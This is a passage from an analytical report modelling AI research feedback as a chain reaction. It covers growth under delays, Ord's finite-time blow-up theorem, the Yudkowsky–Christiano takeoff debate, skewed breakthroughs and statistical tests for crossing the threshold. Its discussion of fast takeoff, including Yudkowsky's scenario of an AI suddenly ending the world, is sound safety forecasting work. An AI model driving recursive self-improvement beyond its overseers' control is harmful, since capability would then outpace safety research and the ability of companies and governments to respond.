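Burtsev works out how fast feedback grows when there is a single loop with a fixed delay. Imagine two identical companies, one of which starts with a small lead in capability. If Burtsev's reproduction number, R, is above one, the lead grows, and its growth rate g satisfies

g + vσ = vσR × e^(−gτ)

Here v is the speed of progress, σ is the hardening (the rate at which progress makes further improvement harder) and τ is the delay before a gain returns as better research. When R is only slightly above one, the solution is approximately

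g = vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

The growth rate passes smoothly through zero as R passes one, so a new crossing is hard to notice. In Burtsev's weak supercritical scenario, the lead would take more than a century to double even at the peak. The supercritical period lasts less than five years, and the lead grows by no more than 3 per cent in that time.

Extra staff or compute raises v and therefore the growth rate g, but g can't exceed ln(R)/τ, however much a company spends. The next table shows this for R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year. The first row uses a pace of research close to the one in Burtsev's scenarios.

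| Pace of research | Time for the lead to double |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years |
| 10 times as fast | 2.4 years |
| 100 times as fast | 12 months |
| Without limit | 10 months |

The limit exists because each gain takes half a year to produce the next, which is only 1.5 times as large. At that rate, doubling takes 1.7 rounds, or about ten months. Halving the delay or raising R to 2.25 would cut this to five months. Burtsev adds that coordination problems and limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once could slow growth well before the delay does.

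Ten months is a bound, though, and a loop could hardly get near it in his scenarios. At 100 times the starting pace, research would cover half the distance to his fixed frontier in about three months, before the first gain had fed back into the research. A loop could come close to the bound only if new paradigms kept moving the frontier outwards.

### When a curve can reach infinity

The growth equation reaches infinity in a finite time when the returns exponent, φ, is above one. Ord argues that this result depends on the simplifying assumption that every gain feeds back immediately.

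Treating stepwise growth as a smooth curve is harmless when the steps are short enough. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl of feedback rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well. In AI research the steps may last months. If each generation adds the square of the current capability, A, the smooth version of the rule reaches infinity in a finite time. In steps, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which is faster than any exponential but always finite. If every step takes the same time, only finitely many steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, whatever rule sets the size of the steps.

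Ord therefore lets the interval, which he calls the generation time, change from one round to the next. His theorem says that capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The intervals have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time.
- The gains have an infinite sum, so that capability passes every level.

For growth to reach an infinite value in finite time, the intervals between rounds must add up to a finite total, so it isn't enough for them to shrink towards zero. Intervals of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has no limit. The first million rounds in the second series take only about 14 units of time, but no finite period contains all the rounds, so the value never becomes infinite in finite time, however fast the gains grow. If the intervals shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01,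 their sum is finite, and even shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on produce an infinite value in finite time.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the work that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. Those systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. If this continues, the doublings take four years in total, after which the speed is infinite. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double with every generation. It is finite if the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, but has no limit if the nth generation is only n times as fast.

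In practice, chips have become harder to improve, and factories take time to produce a new design however fast its designers think. Ord considers it highly unlikely that the time any loop takes can shrink to zero, since every improvement needs some minimum time to take effect. If he is right, the growth curve never becomes vertical.

If doubling times can't fall below some minimum, Ord's theorem rules out infinite speed in a finite time, but it doesn't rule out a change that would overwhelm everyone. Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. After four years, when the original model reaches infinity, six doublings have finished and computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 262,000 times as fast.

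The theorem also applies to whatever quantity the modeller measures, and some quantities can reach infinity without the system changing much. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making them. Ord notes that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, behaves a little like this. It could in principle rise without limit while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test, such as learning from very few examples.

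### The phases of an explosion

If each round multiplies capability by the same factor and the interval has a floor, Ord expects an explosion to pass through these phases:

- Before AI contributes much, human research produces ordinary exponential growth.
- As AI takes over more of the work, the interval shortens towards machine speed. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Once the interval reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
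- Capability approaches some ceiling, perhaps set by the hardware, the kind of algorithm or the training data, and the curve flattens.

Models with an accelerating growth rate would then fit the data only while the interval was falling. The details assume that each round multiplies capability by a constant factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, capability would grow linearly once the interval stopped falling. Ord finds constant multiplication plausible but has no data to show it. A fishing-out effect would reduce the gain from each round.

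People living through an explosion would also find it hard to tell how it would end. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Under the growth equation, this would be the start of a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and stays finite at every date.

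The difference depends on what happens at all later levels of capability, which can't be determined from measurements over a limited range. The returns exponent measured today could rise or fall next year. Ord still counts a measured exponent above one as evidence for an explosion, but he thinks modellers should also look at how the exponent has been changing, and how quickly and how far the interval can fall. Near a borderline, small measurement errors would change the forecast completely.

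The danger doesn't depend on the shape of the growth curve either. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace stayed there, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. A company three months ahead of its rival would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at that rate. Ord warns that AI capability could then advance faster than safety research, and faster than companies and governments can respond. A model with m below one throughout can produce such a speed-up, as the subcritical chains with a steady human source did.

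### Would the change be sudden?

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about what people would see before a powerful feedback loop took hold. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky thinks economic growth could stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly ends the world. Their argument about multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 is part of this disagreement.

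Yudkowsky's strongest argument allows for precursors. He grants that an almost critical pile existed an hour before the critical one, but says that it produced little useful power. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery of humans, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. A system with 95 per cent of the necessary ideas may therefore have far less than 95 per cent of the effect, and people will recognise it as a precursor only afterwards. He also expects regulation and slow institutions to limit the economic effects of any AI too weak to get round them. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of the time.

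Christiano expects AI's contribution to research to rise gradually alongside the human contribution and to overtake it when the two are about equally fast. At that point the field would be moving at roughly twice its human pace. He doubts that AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, since it could already have overtaken them with a doubling time of a year. Human culture, on his account, overtook biological evolution once it became as fast as evolution. He also expects companies to spend so heavily on AI research that no small team finds a large unexploited gain. He allows for a sudden change if people refuse to use AI for research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then change their minds.

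One part of Christiano's forecast has held up. He predicted that poor coding assistants, followed by slightly better ones, would speed up coding a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. Engineers at AI companies now rely on such tools. Yudkowsky wouldn't count this as refuting his view, since he expected that people would always be able to find some precursor.

The delay results weaken Yudkowsky's example near the threshold. A chain with a factor of 1.001 needs 693 generations to double, and one with a factor of 0.999 needs about as many to halve. That many generations take 0.7 seconds for prompt neutrons, about half a day for a loop that takes a minute, and nearly 350 years for one that takes six months. Yudkowsky is right that the two chains eventually have completely different outcomes, but in a slow loop the difference would take longer than a human lifetime to appear.

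But growth that starts gradually can still become fast. If Christiano's doublings of research speed, which take six months and then three, kept halving in length, all of them would fit into a single year, as in Solomonoff's example. This would also require shorter loops or a much larger factor. With a six-month loop, the factor would have to be 4 for research speed to double every three months, and 16 for it to double every 1.5 months. If the loop had a minimum length, the pattern would soon end.

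Yudkowsky's strongest remaining argument rests on the fast loops. In the two-loop example, raising the weekly loop from 0.9 to 1.1 cut the doubling time from nine months to seven weeks, even with the total held at 1.2. Fermi passed through the intermediate stages slowly because he drew the cadmium out a little at a time. An AI company changes its factor in steps, by putting a new model to work on research. If each model is only slightly better than the last, progress will speed up over several releases, as Christiano expects. If a single release carries the weekly loop past one, growth will speed up within weeks, with little sign of it under the previous model.

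## Allowing for rare, large breakthroughs

A multiplication factor of 2 can describe a chain in which every event causes two others, or one in which 49 events out of 50 cause nothing and the other causes 100. The Poisson distribution, which most of the earlier calculations used, is much closer to the first case. AI research may be closer to the second, if a few ideas such as the transformer make most later ones possible.

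Epidemiologists have good data on this problem, because they can sometimes trace who infected whom.

### Superspreaders

In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues used contact-tracing records from eight diseases that spread directly between people. They found that infectiousness was often very uneven, with a few patients causing a large share of the infections.

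In the epidemiological model, each person has an expected number of infections drawn from a gamma distribution with mean m. The number of people they infect then follows a Poisson distribution with that expected number as its mean. Across the population, the number of infections per person follows a negative binomial distribution, which has a dispersion parameter as well as the mean m. Epidemiologists call this parameter k, but reactor physicists use k for the multiplication factor, so this report uses d. The variance is m + m²/d. When d is very large, the distribution is almost Poisson. As d shrinks, fewer people cause most of the infections.

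Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated a dispersion of about 0.16 for the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore. With that value and an average of 2 new infections per case, 66 per cent of cases infect nobody, and the most infectious 13 per cent cause about 80 per cent of infections. With a Poisson distribution and the same average, only 14 per cent infect nobody, and it takes about half the cases to cause 80 per cent of infections.

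Later data show the same pattern. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, a review of 259 studies of the virus that causes COVID-19, covers 9,591 people whose contacts health workers had followed up. Two thirds of them infected nobody, 17 per cent infected one person, and 3 per cent infected more than five. The dispersion was 0.27, but it varies a lot between outbreaks. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* fitted 16 data sets and got values from 0.03 for MERS, a relative of SARS, to 0.85 for one COVID-19 data set.

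### Few starts and many starts

The extinction equation from earlier, x = f(x), works for any offspring distribution. For the negative binomial,

f(x) = (1 + m(1 − x)/d)^(−d)

The table solves it for m = 2.

| Offspring distribution | Events that cause nothing | One chain dies out | Ten chains all die out | Fifty chains all die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 0.20 | 1 in 8 million | practically never |
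| Dispersion 1 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.001 | practically never |
| Dispersion 0.16 | 66% | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.0001 |
| Dispersion 0.1 | 74% | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.003 |

With a dispersion of 0.1, a single chain dies out 89 per cent of the time, mostly because the first event causes no others. The average number of events still doubles every generation, so the few surviving chains must be large. In a late generation they are about seven times as large, on average, as surviving Poisson chains. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues likewise found that diseases that spread unevenly cause rarer but more explosive outbreaks.

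With fifty separate starts, the chance that all fail is only 0.003. The skew therefore matters mainly when few chains start.

How many starts count as "many" depends on how close m is to one. At m = 1.1 and a dispersion of 0.1, a chain survives only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for Poisson offspring. Even a hundred such chains have an 18 per cent chance of all dying out. When m is just above one, the average number of starts needed for one chain to survive is roughly the variance divided by 2(m − 1), so it grows as the skew increases and as m approaches one.

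Human researchers keep starting new chains, so skew only delays the first surviving chain. At m = 2 and a dispersion of 0.1, it takes about nine attempts on average to get one. The delay would be too short to notice if thousands of small improvements a year can each start a chain, but it could last decades if only an idea on the scale of the transformer can.

### How uneven the gains from ideas are

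Nearly all the data on ideas measure how valuable each idea is, not how many later ideas it led to. The two are related if larger gains speed up later research more, as the percentage-gain models assume. But an idea with little value of its own can also lead to many others, and data on gains don't capture that.

The largest clean sample comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Its engineers test a proposed change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with other users. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed about 1,500 of these tests, with about 20 million users in a typical one. Their main measure was the share of searches in which people found what they were looking for, and Microsoft's engineers value a 1 per cent gain in it at hundreds of millions of dollars. The changes moved this measure by 0.001 per cent on average, with a standard deviation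 of 0.063 per cent. The best change raised it by 1.5 per cent, or 24 standard deviations. If the effects had followed a normal distribution, the largest of 1,500 would have been between three and four standard deviations.

Among the 30 largest effects, the number above a given size fell roughly as 1 over that size to the power 1.29, so effects twice as large were about 41 per cent as common. An exponent below 2 means that the variance is infinite if the pattern continues for ever. Thirty points give only a rough estimate, but the exponent was still between 1 and 2 when Azevedo and colleagues fitted all the data and allowed for measurement error. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a later version of their paper attributed 74.8 per cent of Bing's past gains to the top 2 per cent of ideas. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues,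 2019) lists similar findings at Facebook and eBay.

These are all mature websites, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending their results to newer products or other fields. The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to AI research, and its gains were spread more evenly. METR's April classification covers 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast. If they had all contributed equally, each would have given a gain of about 4.6 per cent. Shallow and moderate ideas contributed a factor of about 21, or 89 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Deeper ideas, including Muon, an optimizer that companies later adopted for much larger models, contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

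Two features of the records weaken the case that AI progress consists of many small steps. The records list only ideas that worked, so they omit the failures at the bottom of the distribution. Many of the shallow steps also relied on deep work done elsewhere. One record gained 30 per cent by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library. METR rated the switch as shallow because the contributor only adopted the library, although building it was not shallow. Techniques that competitors took directly from papers or libraries gave 6.7-fold of the 31-fold gain, compared with 1.6-fold for ideas invented in the competition. These imports count as small events within the speedrun, but in a model of the whole field, some of them would be offspring of a few large events.

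Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the reconstructed gain between 2012 and 2023 to two changes. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach separately examined the speedrun's track for a larger model and found that the great majority of records improved on the previous one by a modest factor. He took this to support a "great-algorithms view", in which a few ideas matter most. This is weak evidence, because most steps would also be modest if gains were spread evenly. The two cases differ in how much of the total gain comes from the largest steps. His better argument is that the benefits of the two changes identified in the 2012–2023 study grew strongly with scale, and none of the speedrun's ideas clearly shares that property.

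Whether progress comes mostly from many modest gains or from a few large ones seems to depend on the period and the scale. Modest gains account for most of the progress in a year of work on a small model, but two changes account for most of it over a decade of ever larger models. Two such changes in eleven years suggest a chance of about 30 per cent that at least one arrives in any two-year period. That figure is very rough, because researchers picked out the two changes in hindsight and far more people are now looking for the next one.

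### Estimating a factor that rare ideas carry

Suppose 99 improvements in every 100 lead to 0.7 others on average, and the remaining one leads to 40. The multiplication factor is

0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.09

The chain is supercritical, but in most months it looks subcritical. A laboratory that finds 20 improvements a month will find no large one in 82 per cent of months, and a careful count in those months gives a factor of about 0.7. There is a 9 per cent chance that the laboratory goes a whole year without a large improvement.

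A year with no big improvement among 240 is weak evidence that m is low, because the usual 95 per cent confidence limit still allows big improvements to make up 1.2 per cent of the total, which would put m at 1.19. This argument can be abused, because anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion can say that the next breakthrough will raise m above one. Modellers should have to defend the frequency and size of the breakthroughs they assume using past cases, such as the two changes in eleven years.

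Quiet periods can also occur because few people are working on a problem. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months. No breakthrough caused the drop, and in a comment under the post, the person behind most of the new improvements called them "pretty surface level" and mentioned having looked at language models for only six months, in free time. The earlier lull may have had more to do with how many people were trying than with how many ideas were left. Counting improvements per hour of effort, instead of per month, would avoid mistaking a lack of effort for a lack of ideas.

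Skew also makes estimates of m less precise. With m near one and a dispersion of 0.1, the variance is 11, compared with 1 for Poisson offspring, so a modeller needs 11 times as many traced improvements for the same precision. If offspring numbers had a tail like that of Bing's gains, with an exponent of 1.29, halving the error would take about 22 times as much data, instead of the usual four times.

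Detecting the skew requires counting the offspring of individual improvements, because a chart of total progress won't show it. *Branching Processes* explains that once a population is large, the size of the next generation is nearly normally distributed whatever the offspring distribution, so totals carry little information beyond its mean and variance.

That count must include the improvements that led to no others. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* found that leaving out the cases at the ends of the transmission trees, which infected nobody on record, raised the estimated dispersion about tenfold, and the spread of MERS, Ebola and influenza no longer looked uneven. In the example with a mean of 2 and a dispersion of 0.16, dropping the cases that infected nobody also raises the apparent average factor from 2 to 5.9.

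### When AI automates only the small gains

AI agents have so far been better at small improvements than at large ones. For two weeks in 2026, agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the optimizer-only version of the speedrun. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs and cut the record by 2 per cent, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

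Whether more of this would raise the multiplication factor depends on which small gains AI speeds up. The matrix used earlier for two laboratories can instead track small improvements and breakthroughs separately. As an invented example, suppose that on average a small improvement directly causes 0.1 other small ones and 0.02 breakthroughs, while a breakthrough directly causes 20 small ones and 0.4 other breakthroughs. The multiplication factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

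| What AI changes | Factor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Twice as many small improvements follow from each small one | 0.94 |
| Twice as many small improvements follow from each breakthrough | 1.16 |
| Twice as many breakthroughs follow from each small improvement | 1.16 |

In the second row, AI doubles the rate at which small gains lead to other small gains, but the factor barely changes because those gains lead to little else. In the third row, AI still makes no breakthroughs itself, but it follows up human ones more thoroughly. That takes the chain past the threshold, as long as some of the extra small gains lead to new breakthroughs. If small gains never led to breakthroughs, the factor in both cases would be 0.4, the rate at which breakthroughs cause other breakthroughs.

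The third row is more worrying, and the speedrun is some evidence for it. Much of the speedrun's progress came from people adapting known techniques to a new setting, which is the kind of work current agents can do. A forecast that assumes AI does not affect the threshold until it has an idea as important as the transformer could therefore be wrong.

Small gains can add up, which is the usual reply to worries about skew. A hundred gains of 1 per cent make a system 2.7 times as efficient, and about 34 cuts like Prime Intellect's would halve the number of training steps. At one cut every two weeks, that would take 16 months. But these calculations assume that each new gain takes the same effort to find, and the apple-picking model gives a reason to doubt that. Adding up measured gains also overstates the total, because the winners of a large set of tests include ideas that got lucky. Azevedo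 and colleagues calculate that, with tails like Bing's, a small measured gain is usually mostly luck, whereas a very large one is probably real.

A stronger reply is that breakthroughs may be the top end of the same distribution as small gains. Microsoft's engineers found it very hard to predict which changes would work, and some of the best came from unexpected places. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) concludes that in such a field a company should try more ideas, each with a smaller test. Agents that run thousands of small experiments are well suited to that. If ideas in AI research had Bing's tail exponent of 1.29, trying ten times as many would make the largest gain about six times as large, even if the ideas were no better on average.

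No number of extra tries would produce a large breakthrough if breakthroughs need a kind of thinking that agents don't do. Extra tries could also fail to find the best ideas if those ideas pay off only in large training runs, because small tests can miss them.

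## Reading bursts and power laws as signs of a nearby threshold

Near its threshold, a chain reaction produces many tiny chains and a few enormous ones. Researchers who can't trace which event caused which sometimes use the size or timing of bursts to judge how close a system is to m = 1. They have done this for earthquakes, stock markets and software projects. The method can work, but other processes produce the same pattern, and some of these processes are common in AI research.

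### How large chains get

Let s be the total number of events in a chain that starts with one event. When m is exactly one, the probability of size s is proportional to s^(−3/2), except among the very smallest chains. A chain of 400 events is therefore an eighth as likely as a chain of 100. The share of chains with at least s events falls as s^(−1/2). Papers give the exponent of the same law as either 1.5 or 0.5, depending on which of these two quantities they report.

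When m is below one, the same law holds up to a certain size, and beyond that the probability drops away exponentially. *Self-Organized Branching Processes* gives the cutoff for chains in which each event causes two others with probability p and none otherwise:

cutoff = −2/ln(4p(1 − p))

Here m = 2p, so 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − (1 − m)², and the cutoff is close to 2/(1 − m)², or about 200 events at m = 0.9 and 20,000 at m = 0.99. Halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the cutoff but only doubles the average chain size. The table gives approximate figures for Poisson offspring.

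| m | Chains with at least 100 events | At least 1,000 | At least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 0.001% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 7.1% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

Suppose m is 0.99 and outside work starts one chain a month. Most chains end after a few events, and a chain of 1,000 or more starts only about once in five years, but these long chains contain about three quarters of all events. An observer would see long quiet stretches and an occasional huge cascade, with nothing special about the event that set it off.

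Even when chains are easy to tell apart, the cutoff shows how far m is from the threshold but not which side it is on, because supercritical chains that die out have the same size distribution as subcritical ones. Skewed offspring numbers also raise the cutoff, which can make m look closer to one than it is. With m = 0.9 and a dispersion of 0.1, the cutoff is about 1,900, which a Poisson chain would reach only at about m = 0.97. In AI research, thousands of chains probably overlap at any time, so their total may look smooth however close m is to one.

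### The sandpile

Fermi's group had to bring its pile to the threshold by adding layers. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a system that reaches its threshold by itself. Their model drops grains of sand one at a time onto a grid. A square that holds four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too, and grains pushed past the edge fall off. According to *Sandpile Economics* (2026), the sandpile reaches a state where avalanche sizes follow a power law, without any tuning. Bak and his colleagues called this self-organised criticality.

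*Self-Organized Branching Processes* explains this by treating each avalanche as a chain of topplings. If avalanches are too small to reach the edge, sand builds up, more squares are ready to topple, and m rises. Very large avalanches carry a lot of sand over the edge, so m falls. The two effects balance when one grain leaves, on average, for each grain that arrives. In a very large pile, this balance occurs at m = 1.

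According to *How self-organized criticality works*, a chain becomes critical in the limit where grains arrive very slowly and none disappear along the way. AI research doesn't look like that, because companies have been adding staff and compute quickly and try new ideas before the consequences of earlier ones have played out. It is also unclear what would lower m after a large cascade, as the loss of sand does in a sandpile. Using up easy improvements might, if new ones kept arriving at a steady rate.

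### Cascades of innovation

Economists have long noticed that innovations arrive in clusters and that a few matter far more than the rest. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tried to reproduce this in *A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* (2005). Percolation is the study of how connected paths form on a grid where each square is open with some probability. Above a critical probability, about 59 per cent on an ordinary square grid, an endless path exists. In the model, the squares are technologies, some feasible and some not, and firms search at random near the current frontier. Firms that search more widely are less likely to get stuck. The sizes of innovations are highly skewed and may resemble a power law close to the critical probability.

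That model still needs someone to set the probability near its critical value. *Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2005) removed this requirement by letting successful firms earn larger research budgets and move towards whichever nearby area had the most recent progress. When firms stayed put, innovation sizes roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which is skewed but has a lighter tail than a power law. When firms moved, the sizes followed a power law over at least a hundredfold range, with a slope of almost exactly one whatever the settings. Silverberg and Verspagen interpreted this as self-organised criticality.

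AI companies do move researchers towards whatever has worked lately. But the slope matches neither version of the chain-size law, 1.5 or 0.5. This doesn't rule out a threshold, because *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011) points out that the 1.5 law breaks down for avalanches in two or three dimensions.

In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2007) measured how quickly innovations become rarer with size among the largest ones. They used patent citations from Europe and the United States, surveys of patent values in the Netherlands and Britain, and Harvard's licence revenues. For large s, the share of innovations bigger than s falls in proportion to s^(−α), where α is the tail index. A critical chain would have a tail index of 0.5.

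| Data | Tail index |
|---|---|
| Sizes of critical chains, in theory | 0.5 |
| Financial returns from patents | about 0.6 to 1 |
| Patent citations | 3 to 5 |

The financial figures are fairly close to the theoretical one, but a patent's earnings don't measure the size of a chain. Citation counts are closer to counts of direct offspring, and an index above two means their variance is finite. Silverberg and Verspagen also found that the distributions looked lognormal overall, but with a fatter tail.

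Other models concern creative destruction, Joseph Schumpeter's term for new products driving out old ones. In *Schumpeterian economic dynamics as a quantifiable minimum model of evolution* (2009), the loss of one product can bring down others that depend on it. The simulated economy has calm periods followed by massive restructuring, with power-law cascade sizes, and it reproduces some statistical features of GDP and business failures. *Empirical confirmation of creative destruction from world trade data* (2011) found that countries' export products appear in bursts, and that a model of this kind explains the distribution of appearances and disappearances well. These comparisons show that a system at its threshold could produce such data, but they don't rule out other explanations.

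Software development is a closer parallel to AI research. Sornette (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that the output of open-source projects grows roughly as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice the developers produce about 2.5 times as much. He attributed this to near-critical cascades, in which one contribution prompts others. He counted code changes in five-day windows across 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors, according to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016). An approaching release date could produce the same pattern without any cascade, by raising both the number of active developers and the work each one does.

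### Why a power law is weak evidence

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (*Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, 2009) criticised the usual practice of plotting data on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line. The fitted slope can be badly wrong, and a good fit does not prove a power law, because other distributions also look straight over a limited range. They recommended estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, testing the fit, and comparing it with alternatives such as the lognormal. Of 24 data sets previously described as power laws, they found truly convincing support in only one, the frequencies of words in English text.

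A lognormal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply together, can appear to have the same exponent as a critical chain, −1.5. If the natural logarithm of size has a standard deviation of 3, the slope of its density on logarithmic axes is about −1.3 at ten times the median and −1.8 at a thousand times, and it averages −1.5 over that range.

Steady growth that stops at random can also produce a power law. If projects grow exponentially and their chance of ending per year is half their growth rate, the share that reaches size s falls as s^(−1/2), even though, again, no event causes another.

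### Estimating m from the timing of events

Self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes, use the dates of events instead of the sizes of bursts. They assume that the rate of events at time t is

rate(t) = μ + m × (the sum of w(t − tᵢ) over all earlier events)

where μ is the background rate at which outside events arrive, tᵢ is the date of an earlier event and w is the distribution of generation intervals. Each event raises the rate for a while and adds m further events in total. In effect, this is the renewal equation with an external source.

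*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) describes how to fit the model. Suppose that when an event happens, the background contributes 0.2 events a day to the rate, one earlier event contributes 0.3 and another 0.5. The new event then has a 20 per cent chance of coming from the background, a 30 per cent chance of being the first event's offspring and a 50 per cent chance of being the second's. For each event, adding up the chances that later events are its offspring gives its expected number of offspring, and the average over all events is a new estimate of m. The modeller repeats the calculation until the estimate stops changing, and corrects for recent events whose offspring haven't appeared yet.

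*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) offers a shortcut that needs only the mean and variance of the event counts in long windows:

m ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

Counts of independent events have a variance equal to their mean, which gives m = 0. If the variance is 25 times the mean, m is 0.8. The method gave values of m close to one for financial markets, although according to the paper, markets may not follow such a simple model.

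The main weakness of the approach is that it can mistake an outside change for events causing each other. Suppose events never cause each other, so the true m is 0, but a new chip doubles everyone's output halfway through the record, from an average of 100 events per window to 200. Over the whole record, the mean is 150 and the variance is about 2,650, so the shortcut formula gives m = 0.76 solely because of the chip.

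More elaborate fits have the same problem if they assume a constant background. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) joined stretches of independent events with different rates, so the true m was zero, but the fitted value was around one. A standard check of the fit didn't reject the model. In *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (2014), the true value was 0.5. When outside events arrived in clusters, the typical estimate was too high by 0.17 or 0.31, depending on the assumed distribution of delays. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found that even a varying background gives an overestimate if the modeller makes it too smooth. For this reason, *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) adjusts its counts for the economic cycle before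 estimating how many bankruptcies each bankruptcy triggers.

Assuming a constant m can also mislead. Sornette simulated chains in which m jumped from 0.65 to 1.35 for eight average intervals and then fell back. Models that assumed a single m gave a typical estimate of 0.96, although the true average over time was 0.79. The brief supercritical period therefore looked like a system permanently just below the threshold. Earlier events had caused about 92 per cent of all events, but using that share to estimate m would also have missed the crossing, because a share cannot exceed one.

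Sornette's remedy is to test four explanations against the data: a temporary rise in m, a temporary surge in outside events, both, or neither. The timing of events can help distinguish them because offspring follow their parents after a typical delay, whereas outside events occur independently of earlier ones. In his simulations of a fivefold outside surge, this method cut false alarms from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent. It detected 71 per cent of the real supercritical episodes, down from 78 per cent when a rise in m was the only explanation considered.

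Sornette tested the approach on the 2015 outbreak of MERS in South Korea, which one infected traveller started. Assuming m was constant, he estimated it at 1.77. When he let m change, he got about 27 for the traveller, 3.9 for people who fell ill between 17 and 27 May, and 0.05 for those who fell ill later. Contact tracers had attributed 26 infections to the traveller, which is close to his estimate. Cases kept rising until 1 June, after transmission had collapsed, because people infected earlier were still falling ill. AI progress could likewise keep speeding up for about one generation interval after m had fallen below one.

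### What a test on AI progress would need

There appears to be no published estimate of this kind for AI progress. The closest work is *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026), which fitted a Hawkes model to monthly counts of American AI patent documents from 2014 to 2023 to forecast the counts, not to estimate how many patents each patent causes. The paper also looked for a change in the pattern around four AI milestones of 2022. The month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th of 12 candidate months for such a change, and the top-ranked month had no milestone. This is weak evidence of smooth progress, because the American patent office usually publishes applications about 18 months after filing, so most inventions prompted by ChatGPT would have appeared after 2023.

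A proper test would need a long list of dated improvements. By Sornette's formula, an even chance of detecting a supercritical period requires about 2,000 events in that period if m is 1.05, about 560 if m is 1.1 and about 150 if m is 1.2. A skewed offspring distribution would raise these numbers. With METR's list of 77 NanoGPT records, the test could detect a supercritical period only if m were about 1.3 or more, even with every record in that period.

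The dates would have to be precise. *Community Detection and Growth Potential Prediction from Patent Citation Networks* (2019) had to artificially spread out patents filed at the same time, because its model can't handle simultaneous events. For AI, monthly totals would hide any loop that takes a week. The list would also need the dates when companies received new chips, hired researchers or gained access to a better model, so that the background rate could jump on those dates.

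Measuring the generation interval separately would show how far m is from one. Guessing the interval wrongly can cause false alarms. When Sornette assumed delays twice as long as the true ones, the false-alarm rate during an outside surge rose from 4 to 34 per cent.

Even a partial record of which improvements led to which would be more useful than extra dates. *Branching Processes* notes that once the number of offspring of each event is recorded, estimating their distribution is an ordinary sampling problem. AI agents could supply this record with little effort, because their logs can show which earlier version each successful change started from. But the version an agent started from isn't necessarily what made its change possible, so researchers would have to remove some earlier improvements and check whether the later ones still worked.

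## Judging where AI research stands now

No AI company has published the dated list of improvements that Sornette's test would need, so anyone judging whether AI research has passed its threshold has to rely on growth rates and surveys. In the most complete attempt, a September 2026 calibration, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. Their figures imply a loop strength a little under 0.6, where the threshold is one.

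That conclusion is probably right, but the figure is very rough. Plausible changes to the inputs give anything from about 0.15 to 1.2.

### The September 2026 calibration

The calibration puts numbers on the three factors whose product is the loop strength:

return to research × effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency

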